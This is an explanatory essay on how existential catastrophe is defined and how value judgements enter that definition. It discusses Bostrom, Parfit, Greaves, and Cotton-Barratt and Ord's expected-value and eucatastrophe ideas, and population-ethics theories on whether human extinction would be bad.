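# Normative uncertainty about existential catastrophe and the choice of which risks to reduce

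## What existential risk means and where value judgements enter

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Intelligent life from Earth might die out early, or it might survive but never be able to achieve more than a little of what was once possible. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and badly designed artificial intelligence. How likely each of these is, and what would follow from it, are questions for science and forecasting. Whether the result would be a catastrophe is partly an ethical question, because it depends on what makes a future good. Moral philosophers disagree about that, so two people can agree on every fact about the coming centuries and still disagree about which futures humanity should work hardest to avoid.

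Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) to cover threats that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Philosophers now mostly cite the definition in his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which covers two kinds of threat. One is the "premature" extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the other is a severe and lasting loss of that life's potential for "desirable" development. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) notes that this defines only the risk, and readers have to infer that the catastrophe is the extinction or loss itself.

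Three terms in Bostrom's definition affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. "Premature" excludes the extinction that physics will eventually make unavoidable. If humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential and dies out only when the universe runs out of usable energy, Bostrom calls that an existential success. "Earth-originating intelligent life", which he shortens to "humanity", includes *Homo sapiens* and any descendants or creations of ours that can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. It therefore need not be a loss if our descendants become a different species. "Desirable" explicitly brings in ethics, because judging humanity's potential for desirable development requires some view of what is desirable.

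### Risk, value and two kinds of uncertainty

Value judgements enter with the word "risk", even before the word "desirable". A risk is a prospect that somebody evaluates negatively, so, as Bostrom remarks, what we regard as risky depends on an evaluation. For example, a fall in house prices is a risk to someone selling a house, while a buyer may hope for one. An adviser serving one client can use the client's own preferences as the standard, but Bostrom thinks the standard has to be an ethical one when deciding what a whole society ought to protect itself against.

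He measures the seriousness of a risk by how many people it would affect, how badly it would affect them, and how probable it is. Existential risks are extreme on the first two measures because they would affect all or almost all future generations, and would bring death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Judging how badly people would be affected already requires ranking outcomes. A theory that specifies which outcomes are better than others, and by how much, is called an axiology, or theory of value. Suppose a town can afford either a playground that many children would mildly enjoy or a hospice bed that would spare a few people severe pain. The town could use a survey to find out who would benefit and in what way, but it would need an axiology to decide which result is better.

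Probability here means something close to credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain fairly likely might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. Bostrom has in mind the credence an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available, so something can be risky even if it later turns out to have been harmless. In his example, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters for your decision, even if it is empty.

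The cave is a case of descriptive uncertainty because the walker lacks facts that a look inside would provide. Normative uncertainty (also called moral uncertainty) remains even when the facts are known. A diner may know exactly how the pig on the menu lived and died and still not know whether eating it is wrong. Existential risk involves both kinds of uncertainty. People do not know whether a given disaster will happen, and they do not know whether some possible futures would be disasters at all.

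### The four classes

Bostrom uses the idea of technological maturity to divide existential risks into four classes. A civilisation is technologically mature when its capabilities allow economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Such a civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build computers that run conscious minds. It need not do any of these things, as long as it could do them quickly and easily if it chose.

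| Class | What happens | Example | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | A large asteroid strikes the Earth and kills everyone | Descriptive |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable global regime blocks further technological change | Descriptive |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Machines without conscious experience replace human beings | Normative |
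| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation destroys ours | Normative |

Stagnation can also take the form of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or of a long cycle of collapses and recoveries that never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw later, and "dismally" means that the future realises only a small part of its potential value. The starkest case is the civilisation of unconscious machines, which might be immensely rich and capable with (arguably) nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. A flawed future may also begin well and then decay, for instance because humanity reached maturity already split into factions that can never reunite. Bostrom includes subsequent ruination for completeness,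 but he thinks people today can do nothing about it beyond helping humanity reach maturity in good shape.

The last column of the table reports Bostrom's own claim. Facts about population and technology are enough to tell whether humanity has gone extinct or has stayed below technological maturity, but judging whether a mature civilisation is dismally flawed also requires a view about value. Bostrom concludes that existential risk is in part an evaluative notion, and he compares it with "democracy". A black hole or a jar of sterile pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but classifying some other things requires taking a stand on a normative question. (A state that holds fair elections but denies the vote to a tenth of its adult residents might be such a case.) Similarly, an asteroid that kills everyone is plainly an existential catastrophe, but a galaxy of contented but very simple minds is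 one only on certain views about what matters.

A classification can rest on a value judgement without being controversial. Bostrom describes a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers left unused, and expects general agreement that this future would be dismally flawed. Agreement is harder to reach about futures that are rich, strange and good in some respects.

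Bostrom's earlier paper shows how far a value judgement can move the boundary of existential risk. It used different names for the classes of risk, and defined a "shriek" as a future in which some advanced "posthuman" civilisation arises but covers only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom admitted that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. For example, many people now alive badly want to live to see a posthuman civilisation. If a desirable future is one that contains as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, since nearly all of them would be dead by then unless life extension or the freezing of bodies had saved them. Almost nobody would list that scenario beside nuclear war, but leaving it out depends on a judgement about whose lives a good future has to include,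 which Bostrom left open.

The descriptive half is not quite free of ethics either, because the criteria for permanent stagnation are descriptive but the reason for including that class is a value judgement. On the general definition, a surviving humanity suffers an existential catastrophe only if it loses its potential for *desirable* development. Yet a civilisation that stays below technological maturity for ever counts as permanently stagnant, however well its members live. Bostrom justifies this by arguing that losing the chance of maturity is, on the face of it, an enormous loss, because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Someone who thought a modest, stable, contented society as good a future as any could agree that it had stagnated but deny that it had lost anything desirable.

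### Falling under the concept and being worth preventing

Bostrom counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, including those that would be fairly benign on some theories of value. He expects that existential catastrophes would usually be bad, and he argues that many moral outlooks agree on this, but he writes that their badness is "on no account a conceptual truth". An existential catastrophe might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

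This is easy to miss because the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe" suggests otherwise, and because Bostrom had earlier taken a different view. In 2002 he considered a case in which people become convinced that life is not worth living and choose to die out. If it really were better not to exist, as Silenus tells King Midas in the Greek myth, Bostrom thought we should not count their extinction as an existential disaster. On his 2013 account, it would still count as an existential catastrophe, and the pessimist would have to argue that this particular catastrophe is not worth preventing.

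Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe is a separate question from whether it is worth preventing. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for a decade and then fell would have been worth almost any effort to prevent, but Bostrom does not class it as existential because humanity could eventually recover. Extinction does count as existential, but whether it is worth preventing depends on axiology, and Greaves observes that it is controversial whether early extinction would be bad at all. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, shows that little of this dispute concerns the facts. Even if the people who exist in any case are equally well off whether or not humanity continues, and all the additional people would be happy, some philosophers hold that extinction would be worse than survival, a few that it would be better, and others (Roberts among them) that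 it would, with certain restrictions, be neither.

Members of the public also disagree about whether human extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people about extinction within the next hundred years. About 69% of the Americans and 70% of the Chinese participants said it would be bad, 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The samples are small. Most participants also pictured a violent event with a great deal of suffering, so their answers partly reflect horror at the deaths themselves.

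Disagreement about value therefore enters at different points for different risks. People with opposed moral views can agree on what extinction is and how probable it is, yet disagree about how much it matters. With flawed realization, the disagreement starts earlier, over which futures belong in the category. Greaves treats these as two ways a definition can handle moral disagreement, and finds neither clearly better for useful discussion. Bostrom's concept of existential risk includes both, so two forecasters with identical beliefs about the future can report different totals for existential risk because they count different futures as flawed.

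### The war that kills 99%

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction would be much worse than other disasters in 1984, in a passage that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

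Counting deaths gives the opposite result. In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the total war kills another 80 million, so the first difference is 99 times the second. Parfit's answer depends on what happens after the war. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. The total war therefore prevents most of human history, which would still lie ahead if the survivors of the 99% war rebuilt.

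Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, they will have 10¹⁸ years of life between them, or at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, which is more than a million for each person now alive. His estimates are enormously higher if humanity settles space or if minds can run on computers. These figures measure a loss only if we accept assumptions that he states, namely that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. From these assumptions he arrives at "maxipok", his rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

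The assumption about people who do not yet exist matters most, but Parfit's ordering holds even if that assumption is weakened a great deal. If each future life has a millionth of the weight of a present one, 10¹⁶ future lives still outweigh the 7.92 billion dead. If future lives have no weight, the total war is worse than the 99% war only by 80 million deaths and the loss of whatever else the survivors would have cared about. If most future lives would be bad, the loss of the future counts in favour of the total war. None of these changes alters the facts about the two wars. Parfit's ordering also depends on the survivors recovering. If they never did, the 99% war would itself be an existential catastrophe of the stagnation kind.

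Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the comparison to members of the British public, with 80% of people dying instead of 99%. As Parfit had guessed, most people found the first difference greater. Of the 213 who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% found the second difference greater. The share rose to 50% in a separate group reminded of the long-term consequences, and to 77% in a group told that survivors would go on to a very long future better than the present in every conceivable way. An American sample showed the same pattern at lower levels (19%, 39% and 67%). These results suggest that many people who disagree with Parfit at first are thinking about the deaths and leaving out the future, and that their answer depends on how good they expect that future to be, though the results cannot show who is right about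 extinction.

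## Rival definitions of existential catastrophe

If the survivors of Parfit's 99% war never rebuilt, humanity would survive but lose most of its future. Bostrom's definition covers that outcome, but it doesn't specify how much potential humanity must lose or what "potential" means. Greaves compares Bostrom's definition with several alternatives, testing each on cases where most people have a fairly firm view of what should count. Some of the differences seem minor, but a few of them can change an estimate of existential risk severalfold.

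### Extinction

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. It is easy to understand and requires no ethical judgment to apply. Greaves rejects it because only premature extinction matters and because another species could take our place without loss, both of which Bostrom's wording already allows for. She adds that such successors would need our sentience (the capacity for conscious experience) as well as our intelligence. If people left a ruined Earth and lived equally well on other planets, that would not be an existential catastrophe either. With these changes, an existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient.

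Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* describes three futures in which the species survives but something important seems to have ended. In the first, a disaster leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and human bodies live on without science, art or complex language. In the third, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a repressive world government. Greaves's revised definition covers the virus case, because intelligent life would have ended, but not the other two.

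An extinction definition can also put the catastrophe at the wrong date. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, but most of the damage happened when the regime took over, because from then on something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still like the extinction definition for its clarity, and they recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever a speaker means the risk of extinction.

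### Loss of actual value

To include cases like the permanent regime, Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the difference between how good the world will be and how good it would be if humanity had gone extinct at once and painlessly. This makes "a large fraction" meaningful even if value has no natural zero point. It also leaves out value that has nothing to do with us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

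On this definition, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on how things actually turn out. People just after a global takeover could think it very likely that the regime would last forever, but they could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened. If the regime fell after twenty years, the takeover would not have been one. They could still speak of existential risk, because preventing a takeover that would probably be permanent reduces the chance of an enormous loss.

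A stranger consequence is that trivial acts can be existential catastrophes. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The delay slightly changes who meets whom, different people are born, and a century later one of them founds a permanent tyranny. Your help caused the loss, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little odd but not clearly mistaken. It would not justify spending anything to stop people helping each other across roads, because you could not have foreseen the tyranny and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to one.

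Counting only harm that forms part of the event itself, as the drownings formed part of the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, would exclude the road crossing but also nearly everything else, since most of the harm from an existential catastrophe is spread over the ages that follow it. Counting only fairly predictable harm works better. But predictability is a matter of probability, and once the definition includes probabilities, it is simpler to define the loss in terms of expected value.

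### Loss of expected value

The expected value of the future is the average value of the ways it might go, weighted by probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of this expected value. Their example is a takeover by a tyranny from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. On Bostrom's definition, it is hard to say whether the takeover is existential. If it is, a later escape would show that the loss was not permanent after all. If it is not, the concept excludes the kind of event that people most need to prevent. On the expected-value definition, the takeover is existential as soon as it happens, because it makes a good future very unlikely.

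Greaves writes the condition as an inequality. Let *V* be the value of the future, *p* the probabilities before the event, *C* the event in question, and *X* the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. *E*[*V*, *p*] is then the expected value of the future, and *p*(·|*C*) stands for the probabilities once we take *C* to happen. *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*(·|*C*)] > α × (*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*(·|*X*)])

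To count as an existential catastrophe, an event must cause a loss greater than a fraction α of the loss extinction would cause. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

The choice of α can change an estimate of existential risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation, extinction is worth 0 and a permanent tyranny is worth 30. Extinction loses all of the expected value and the tyranny loses 70% of it, so the tyranny is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of 2% this century and the tyranny 10% would put existential risk at 12% on the lower threshold and 2% on the higher one, without changing her view of what will happen or how bad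 it would be. One commenter in the online discussion of *Against Maxipok*, an essay criticising Bostrom's rule of thumb, used the higher threshold, treating futures less than a tenth as good as the alternative as existential catastrophes.

The fraction lost also depends on the starting point, which is the expected value of the future, not the value of the best possible future. If a pessimist gives the future an expected value of only 40, the same tyranny would reduce it by 10. That is a quarter of the total, so by her estimate the tyranny is not existential on either threshold.

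The expected value against which losses are measured also changes after each event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if humanity falls under the tyranny and later loses its slight hope of escape, it has suffered two existential catastrophes. This works if life under the regime is worth nothing. With a 1% chance of escaping to a future worth 100, the takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 1, and the end of hope lowers it from 1 to 0. The second event destroys all the remaining expected value, although that loss is much smaller than the 99 lost in the takeover. But if life under the tyranny is worth 30, the end of hope only lowers expected value from 30.7 to 30, which is far short of either threshold. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention therefore needs to know how large the loss would be, as well as whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

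### Existential eucatastrophes

If humanity escaped from the worthless tyranny, expected value would jump from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". Greaves requires the gain to be at least comparable to the total expected value that humanity's future already had. The origin of life on Earth probably qualifies, as does getting past any "great filter", an improbable step without which intelligent life could not have developed. The successful settlement of space might be a future example.

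The escape also shows why the new term is useful. It lets us describe what happened as an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. People who had feared the takeover were right on the evidence they had, even though things ended well.

Pursuing eucatastrophes is less clearly a different project from preventing catastrophes. Greaves describes a development that would make the future far better, though even without it the future would be far better than extinction. For example, the future might have a value of 100 with this development, 10 without it, and 0 if humanity goes extinct.

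| Probability of the development | Expected value now | Change if it happens | Change if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 99% | 99.1 | +0.9 | −89.1 |
| 1% | 10.9 | +89.1 | −0.9 |

If success and failure are equally likely, success would be a eucatastrophe and failure a catastrophe (taking 50% as the threshold), so making success likelier both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. When success is nearly certain or very unlikely, making it likelier does only one of these. The two can also differ because of what people count as an event. People would call the founding of the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but not the failure ever to found one, so "catastrophe" seems the wrong word for that failure. Greaves leaves open whether there are many eucatastrophes that people could bring about.

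### When extinction is not very bad

The inequality uses extinction as its measure of a very large loss. Greaves adopts this measure for simplicity and warns that it identifies very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Under some theories it is not, for instance because they give suffering much more weight than happiness.

Greaves does not work through such a case, but suppose that on some theory the future is worth −10 and extinction 0, and that α is 50%. The loss from extinction is then −10, meaning a gain of 10, and half of that loss is −5. An event counts as an existential catastrophe if the loss from it is greater than −5. An event that changes nothing therefore counts, because its loss is 0, but extinction does not, because its loss is −10. A reform that improved the future from −10 to −6 would also count, because its loss is −4. The results for extinction and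 for the event that changes nothing are the same for every α between 0 and 1.

Given what this theory implies about the future, it is reasonable that extinction does not count as an existential catastrophe. But no theory should imply that a day on which nothing significant happens is an existential catastrophe.

The test becomes unreliable even while the future's expected value is still positive. Suppose someone gives a 51% chance to a future worth 100 and a 49% chance to one worth −100, for an expected value of 2. If an election shifts the odds one percentage point the wrong way, the expected value falls to 0, and the election is exactly as bad as extinction. That may be a fair account of how she ought to compare the two events, but it also means that an event can count as an existential catastrophe even when the loss is small compared with what is at stake in the future.

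People who do not think extinction very bad still need a word for the worst things that could happen to humanity, and Greaves expects them to apply it to some of the same scenarios, such as a tyranny that technology makes permanent. They would need a different benchmark, which would depend on why they do not mind extinction. If the reason is the harm humans do to animals, she suggests measuring how much of the value of human lives alone an extinction would destroy. She offers no benchmark for theories that give priority to suffering. So someone who is unsure which theory is right cannot simply apply the inequality under each and count how many times an event qualifies as a catastrophe, because almost every event would qualify under the theory on which the future is worth −10.

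### A catastrophe and its discovery

Expected value depends on probabilities, which change when people learn things. Greaves illustrates the difficulty with a case she calls "secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people have good reason to hope it will win. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. If the public then finds out, it seems natural to say that the catastrophe came with the takeover and that the discovery is only terrible news about it.

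The definition gives that answer only if we are careful about how the event changes the probabilities. Take the earlier values of 100 for a free future and 30 for a permanent tyranny, and suppose that before the discovery the public's evidence supports a 10% credence that the regime is permanent. The expected value of the future is then 93. The usual way to update on news is conditioning, which means discarding every possibility that the news rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Compelling evidence that the regime is permanent is very unlikely to turn up unless the regime really is permanent, so conditioning on the discovery lowers the expected value to about 30. The loss of 63 is more than half of 93, so at a 50% threshold the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe.

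Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, in which we suppose that the event happens and change only what it would cause. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent. So in the 90% of cases where the regime could still fall, we suppose that people find misleading evidence and that the regime's real prospects stay the same. Expected value remains 93, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. A permanent takeover still counts, because it makes the future worse whether or not anybody knows it is permanent. The same distinction between evidence and causes matters in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about acts that are evidence of a good outcome but do not help cause it. Greaves admits that counting the discovery as a catastrophe would do little harm in practice, since people plausibly cannot make such bad news less likely without also making good news less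 likely.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the difficulty by using objective probabilities. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a reader objected that if probabilities reflected what people know, learning that a comet was about to hit the Earth would itself be a catastrophe. One of the two replied that they had specified objective probabilities to avoid this, though value in their definition was "deliberately subjective". This author thought of an objective probability as roughly an average over the opinions of many hypothetical observers, and admitted that the details were tricky.

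Greaves takes objective chance seriously. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war at between one in three and even, which seems to make sense even if the laws of physics had already fixed the outcome. In secret lock-in, the objective chance of recovery falls at the takeover and doesn't change when people find out, which is the result we wanted. But such chances depend on the level at which we describe the world, and might differ between chemistry, psychology and political science. Greaves finds this complication unhelpful and leans towards evidential probabilities, the ones that the evaluator's evidence supports.

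This choice also has a problem. If a permanent tyranny had begun in 2010 and everyone had known about it since, the probabilities in 2023 would already reflect it. Supposing that it had happened would not change them, so judged by the evidence available in 2023, it would not be a catastrophe. Greaves answers that we should judge it by the evidence people had before it happened.

Her preferred definition combines these choices, counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large share of humanity's expected value, measured against painless extinction, with evidential probabilities and imaging. She does not claim to have refuted the alternatives, and she thinks it matters more that people say clearly which definition they are using.

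### Loss of potential

Most writers on existential risk talk about potential instead of expected value. *The precipice* (Ord 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and losing that potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. Those futures may contain no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck for ever in a terrible form. Ord's "humanity" does not exclude the good that we might do for animals or other beings. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons.

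The destruction of our potential need not be complete. Ord also leaves the threshold vague, although he says that very little of our potential remains after an existential catastrophe, which suggests a loss nearer 90% than 50%. The catastrophe also need not look like destruction at the time. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* highlights Ord's claim that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would count, if our potential is far greater than what we have now. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at first but the long-term result may be disastrous.

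Ord deliberately does not define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Greaves considers three definitions, one of which equates potential with the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, and even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. A more realistic problem case is a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so by this definition humanity has lost no potential.

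Alternatively, potential might be how well things would go, in expectation, if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Many of the scenarios that people worry about would then not count as existential catastrophes, since they are bad because humanity will not act that way. A tyranny might collapse if everyone refused its orders at once, so it might leave potential in this sense intact even if nobody expects such a refusal. Greaves concludes that the remaining option, equating potential with expected value, is the best one. Defining existential catastrophe by lost potential is then equivalent in theory to defining it by lost expected value, and she thinks it less confusing to speak of expected value directly.

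The vagueness of "potential" might matter less if everyone could recognise the clear cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), an AI policy paper, relies on something like this when it treats existential catastrophe as a "natural boundary" between permanent and reversible disasters. The boundary is sharp enough for extinction, but if a regime has a 1% or 10% chance of falling, somebody has to decide how small the chance of recovery must be for the disaster to count as permanent.

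The word "potential" can also imply an unstated theory of value. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that the concept of existential catastrophe covers a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies but never spreads through the universe. If so, Arepo argues, universal adoption of a population ethics that does not simply add up the value of all lives would be an existential catastrophe, since it might remove the main reason to expand. Arepo favours adding up but still thinks that terminology should not settle the matter. The complaint is fair against people who assume that humanity's potential must be measured in numbers of happy lives. It is a weaker objection to Ord's definition, because somebody with a different theory of value can say that the happy civilisation fulfilled its potential.

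### Definitions without value judgements

Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to Greaves, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Some scientific settings discourage explicit talk of value, and people with opposed ethical views might find it easier to agree on what had happened. *Democratising Risk* makes the related criticism that the field's abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral assumptions, which can affect which risks researchers prioritise.

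Suppose researchers adopted a descriptive definition of existential catastrophe, such as a fall in the human population to below ten million for at least 100,000 years. People could then agree on whether one had occurred, and debate its probability without appealing to philosophy, however much they disagreed about ethics. But the definition would exclude a permanent tyranny over ten billion people and include a small population living wonderfully for 100,000 years. Adjusting the numbers would not solve this, because few people, if any, think that population size alone makes a future good or bad.

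Greaves knows of no purely descriptive definition except those in terms of extinction. She thinks people usually arrive at more descriptive wording by starting with an evaluative concept and describing the cases they believe matter most. Someone with different values, or different beliefs about what is likely, will think the description has missed something. She suggests that scientists keep the concept evaluative, use it to choose which events to worry about, and then study those events in ordinary factual terms.

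*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines existential AI risk by the permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's future potential. It distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment. Extinction means the disappearance of all living humans, which is a purely descriptive criterion. Disempowerment means the permanent loss of "meaningful influence", and people may well disagree about which kinds of influence are meaningful.

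Even the word "permanent" in Greaves's definition narrows the concept in this way. She imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than anyone expects to live from 2200 onwards, and tortures them all for their whole lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, this would lower expected value by as much as extinction would. Greaves's definition excludes the case because the harm is not permanent. She accepts this because the case is unrealistic and the dangers that actually concern people would reduce value across the whole future. Anyone who thought brief suffering on such a scale was a serious possibility would have reason to drop the permanence condition.

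## Whether human extinction would be a catastrophe

Greaves's definition compares every disaster with the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and it assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Whether that is true depends on population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, examines the main theories. Depending on which is right, the end of humanity could be an astronomical loss, a modest loss, no loss or an improvement.

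The theories are easiest to compare using one invented example. Suppose everyone now alive will live out their life exactly as well as they would have anyway, but nobody will have any more children. If humanity continued instead, another 100 billion people would live, 90 billion with good lives at a welfare level of 10 and 10 billion with terrible lives at −10. A life at 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. This example leaves out animals for now. On most theories, extinction would be worse if it also cut short the lives of the eight billion people now alive, but the theories disagree mainly about the 100 billion who would never be born.

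How bad extinction would be also depends on what we compare it with. If a virus that would have killed everyone instead left a few sick survivors in a ruined world, survival might look hardly better than extinction. Mogensen gives the analogy of a young woman who is killed when she steps in front of a bus. We judge how bad her death is by imagining that the bus never hit her, not that she survived the collision and died of her injuries a few weeks later. He likewise compares extinction with a future in which its cause is absent, as far as we can imagine that cause away.

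### Adding up welfare

On total utilitarianism, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. The future in the example contains 90 × 10 − 10 × 10 = 800 units (in billions), so extinction would mean a loss of 800. An additional good life adds the same amount however many people there already are, so the loss grows in proportion to the size of the future.

Bostrom uses his estimate of at least 10¹⁶ possible future lives on Earth to calculate the value of reducing existential risk. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would save a hundred million lives in expectation (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸), although the change would be far too small for anyone to detect. Cutting it by one in ten million would be worth as much as saving a billion people for certain.

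Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, challenges this conclusion by arguing that such calculations often overestimate the size of the future because they ignore background risk, the other dangers humanity will still face if it escapes this one. (The other two mistakes are focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in a given period, and neglecting how populations change.) Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to survive only nine more on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that is about nine billion lives instead of 10¹⁶, and the same 10⁻⁸ cut in risk is worth 90 lives. Defenders of the larger estimates can reply, as Ord does, that the present level of danger is unusual and unlikely to last more than a few centuries. If risk later falls close to zero,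 the calculation should again include most of the long future.

Another way is to question whether the future would be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, challenges Bostrom's assumption that future lives would usually be worth living. It argues that nobody can forecast this over millions of years, since experts' political and economic forecasts are close to chance after about five years. If we know nothing about the distant future, it may be reasonable to think a good one exactly as likely as an equally bad one. The expected value of everything after the present generation is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth roughly the lives of the people the disaster would kill. This argument depends on treating complete ignorance as a 50% credence in each direction, which many philosophers reject. It also requires ignoring all the evidence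 that human life has been improving, which is hard to justify. But it does show that total utilitarianism alone does not make extinction bad.

Many philosophers object to total utilitarianism itself because it seems to imply what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any large population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. One reply, *lexical* total utilitarianism, still adds up welfare across lives but gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as understanding or autonomy and one for simple pleasures. We compare populations by their total higher goods and use total simple pleasures only to break ties, so no number of lives with only simple pleasures can outweigh one life rich in higher goods. On this view, extinction in the example is still a great loss if the good lives contain higher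 goods.

### Critical levels, averages and equality

Critical-level utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare before adding. A new person makes the world better only if their welfare is above *c*. With *c* = 5, the future in the example is worth 800 − 500 = 300, so extinction is still a loss, though a smaller one. With *c* = 9, the future is worth 800 − 900 = −100, so extinction is an improvement, even though nine in ten of the people it prevents would have had welfare above 9. In general, extinction is a loss if and only if the future's average welfare would be above *c*.

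The theory also favours one long life with a welfare of 10 over two shorter lives of 5 each. But it implies that adding people who are glad to be alive can make the world worse than adding people in misery. If *c* is 5, a hundred new people at level 1 contribute −400, while ten new people at −10 contribute only −150. Defenders can reply that every theory of population ethics has some implication that is hard to accept. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory that ranks populations by people's welfare can satisfy every condition on a short list, though each condition looks hard to deny.

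Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare per person. If 100 billion people have lived so far with an average welfare of 6, another 100 billion averaging 8 would raise the overall average to 7, so extinction would leave it one point lower. If the people so far had averaged 9, the same future would lower the average to 8.5, and extinction would prevent that fall. Whether extinction would be bad therefore depends on the welfare of people we cannot affect. Parfit showed how odd this is with a case in which tyrants torture nearly everybody and will torture any children slightly less. The average view implies that it would be better to have the children.

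Most philosophers think this refutes the view, though Mogensen and his colleagues found that other people are less sure. Participants tended to approve of adding miserable people when this raised the average if they were comparing concrete populations, but tended to disapprove mildly when asked in the abstract (a mean of 3.31 on a scale from 1, very bad, to 7, very good, with 4 as neutral). *Variable value* theories, on which extra people matter a lot in a small population and very little in a large one, have much the same problem once enough people have lived.

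The average may also have to include animals. Most creatures that have ever had welfare have been wild animals, and some biologists and philosophers fear that most of their lives are bad, because many species produce huge numbers of young that nearly all die at once. If so, the average so far is below zero, and human survival could raise it even if future human lives were slightly bad on balance. Life on other planets would count too, so an average utilitarian may need to know how well it is going to judge whether human extinction would be bad.

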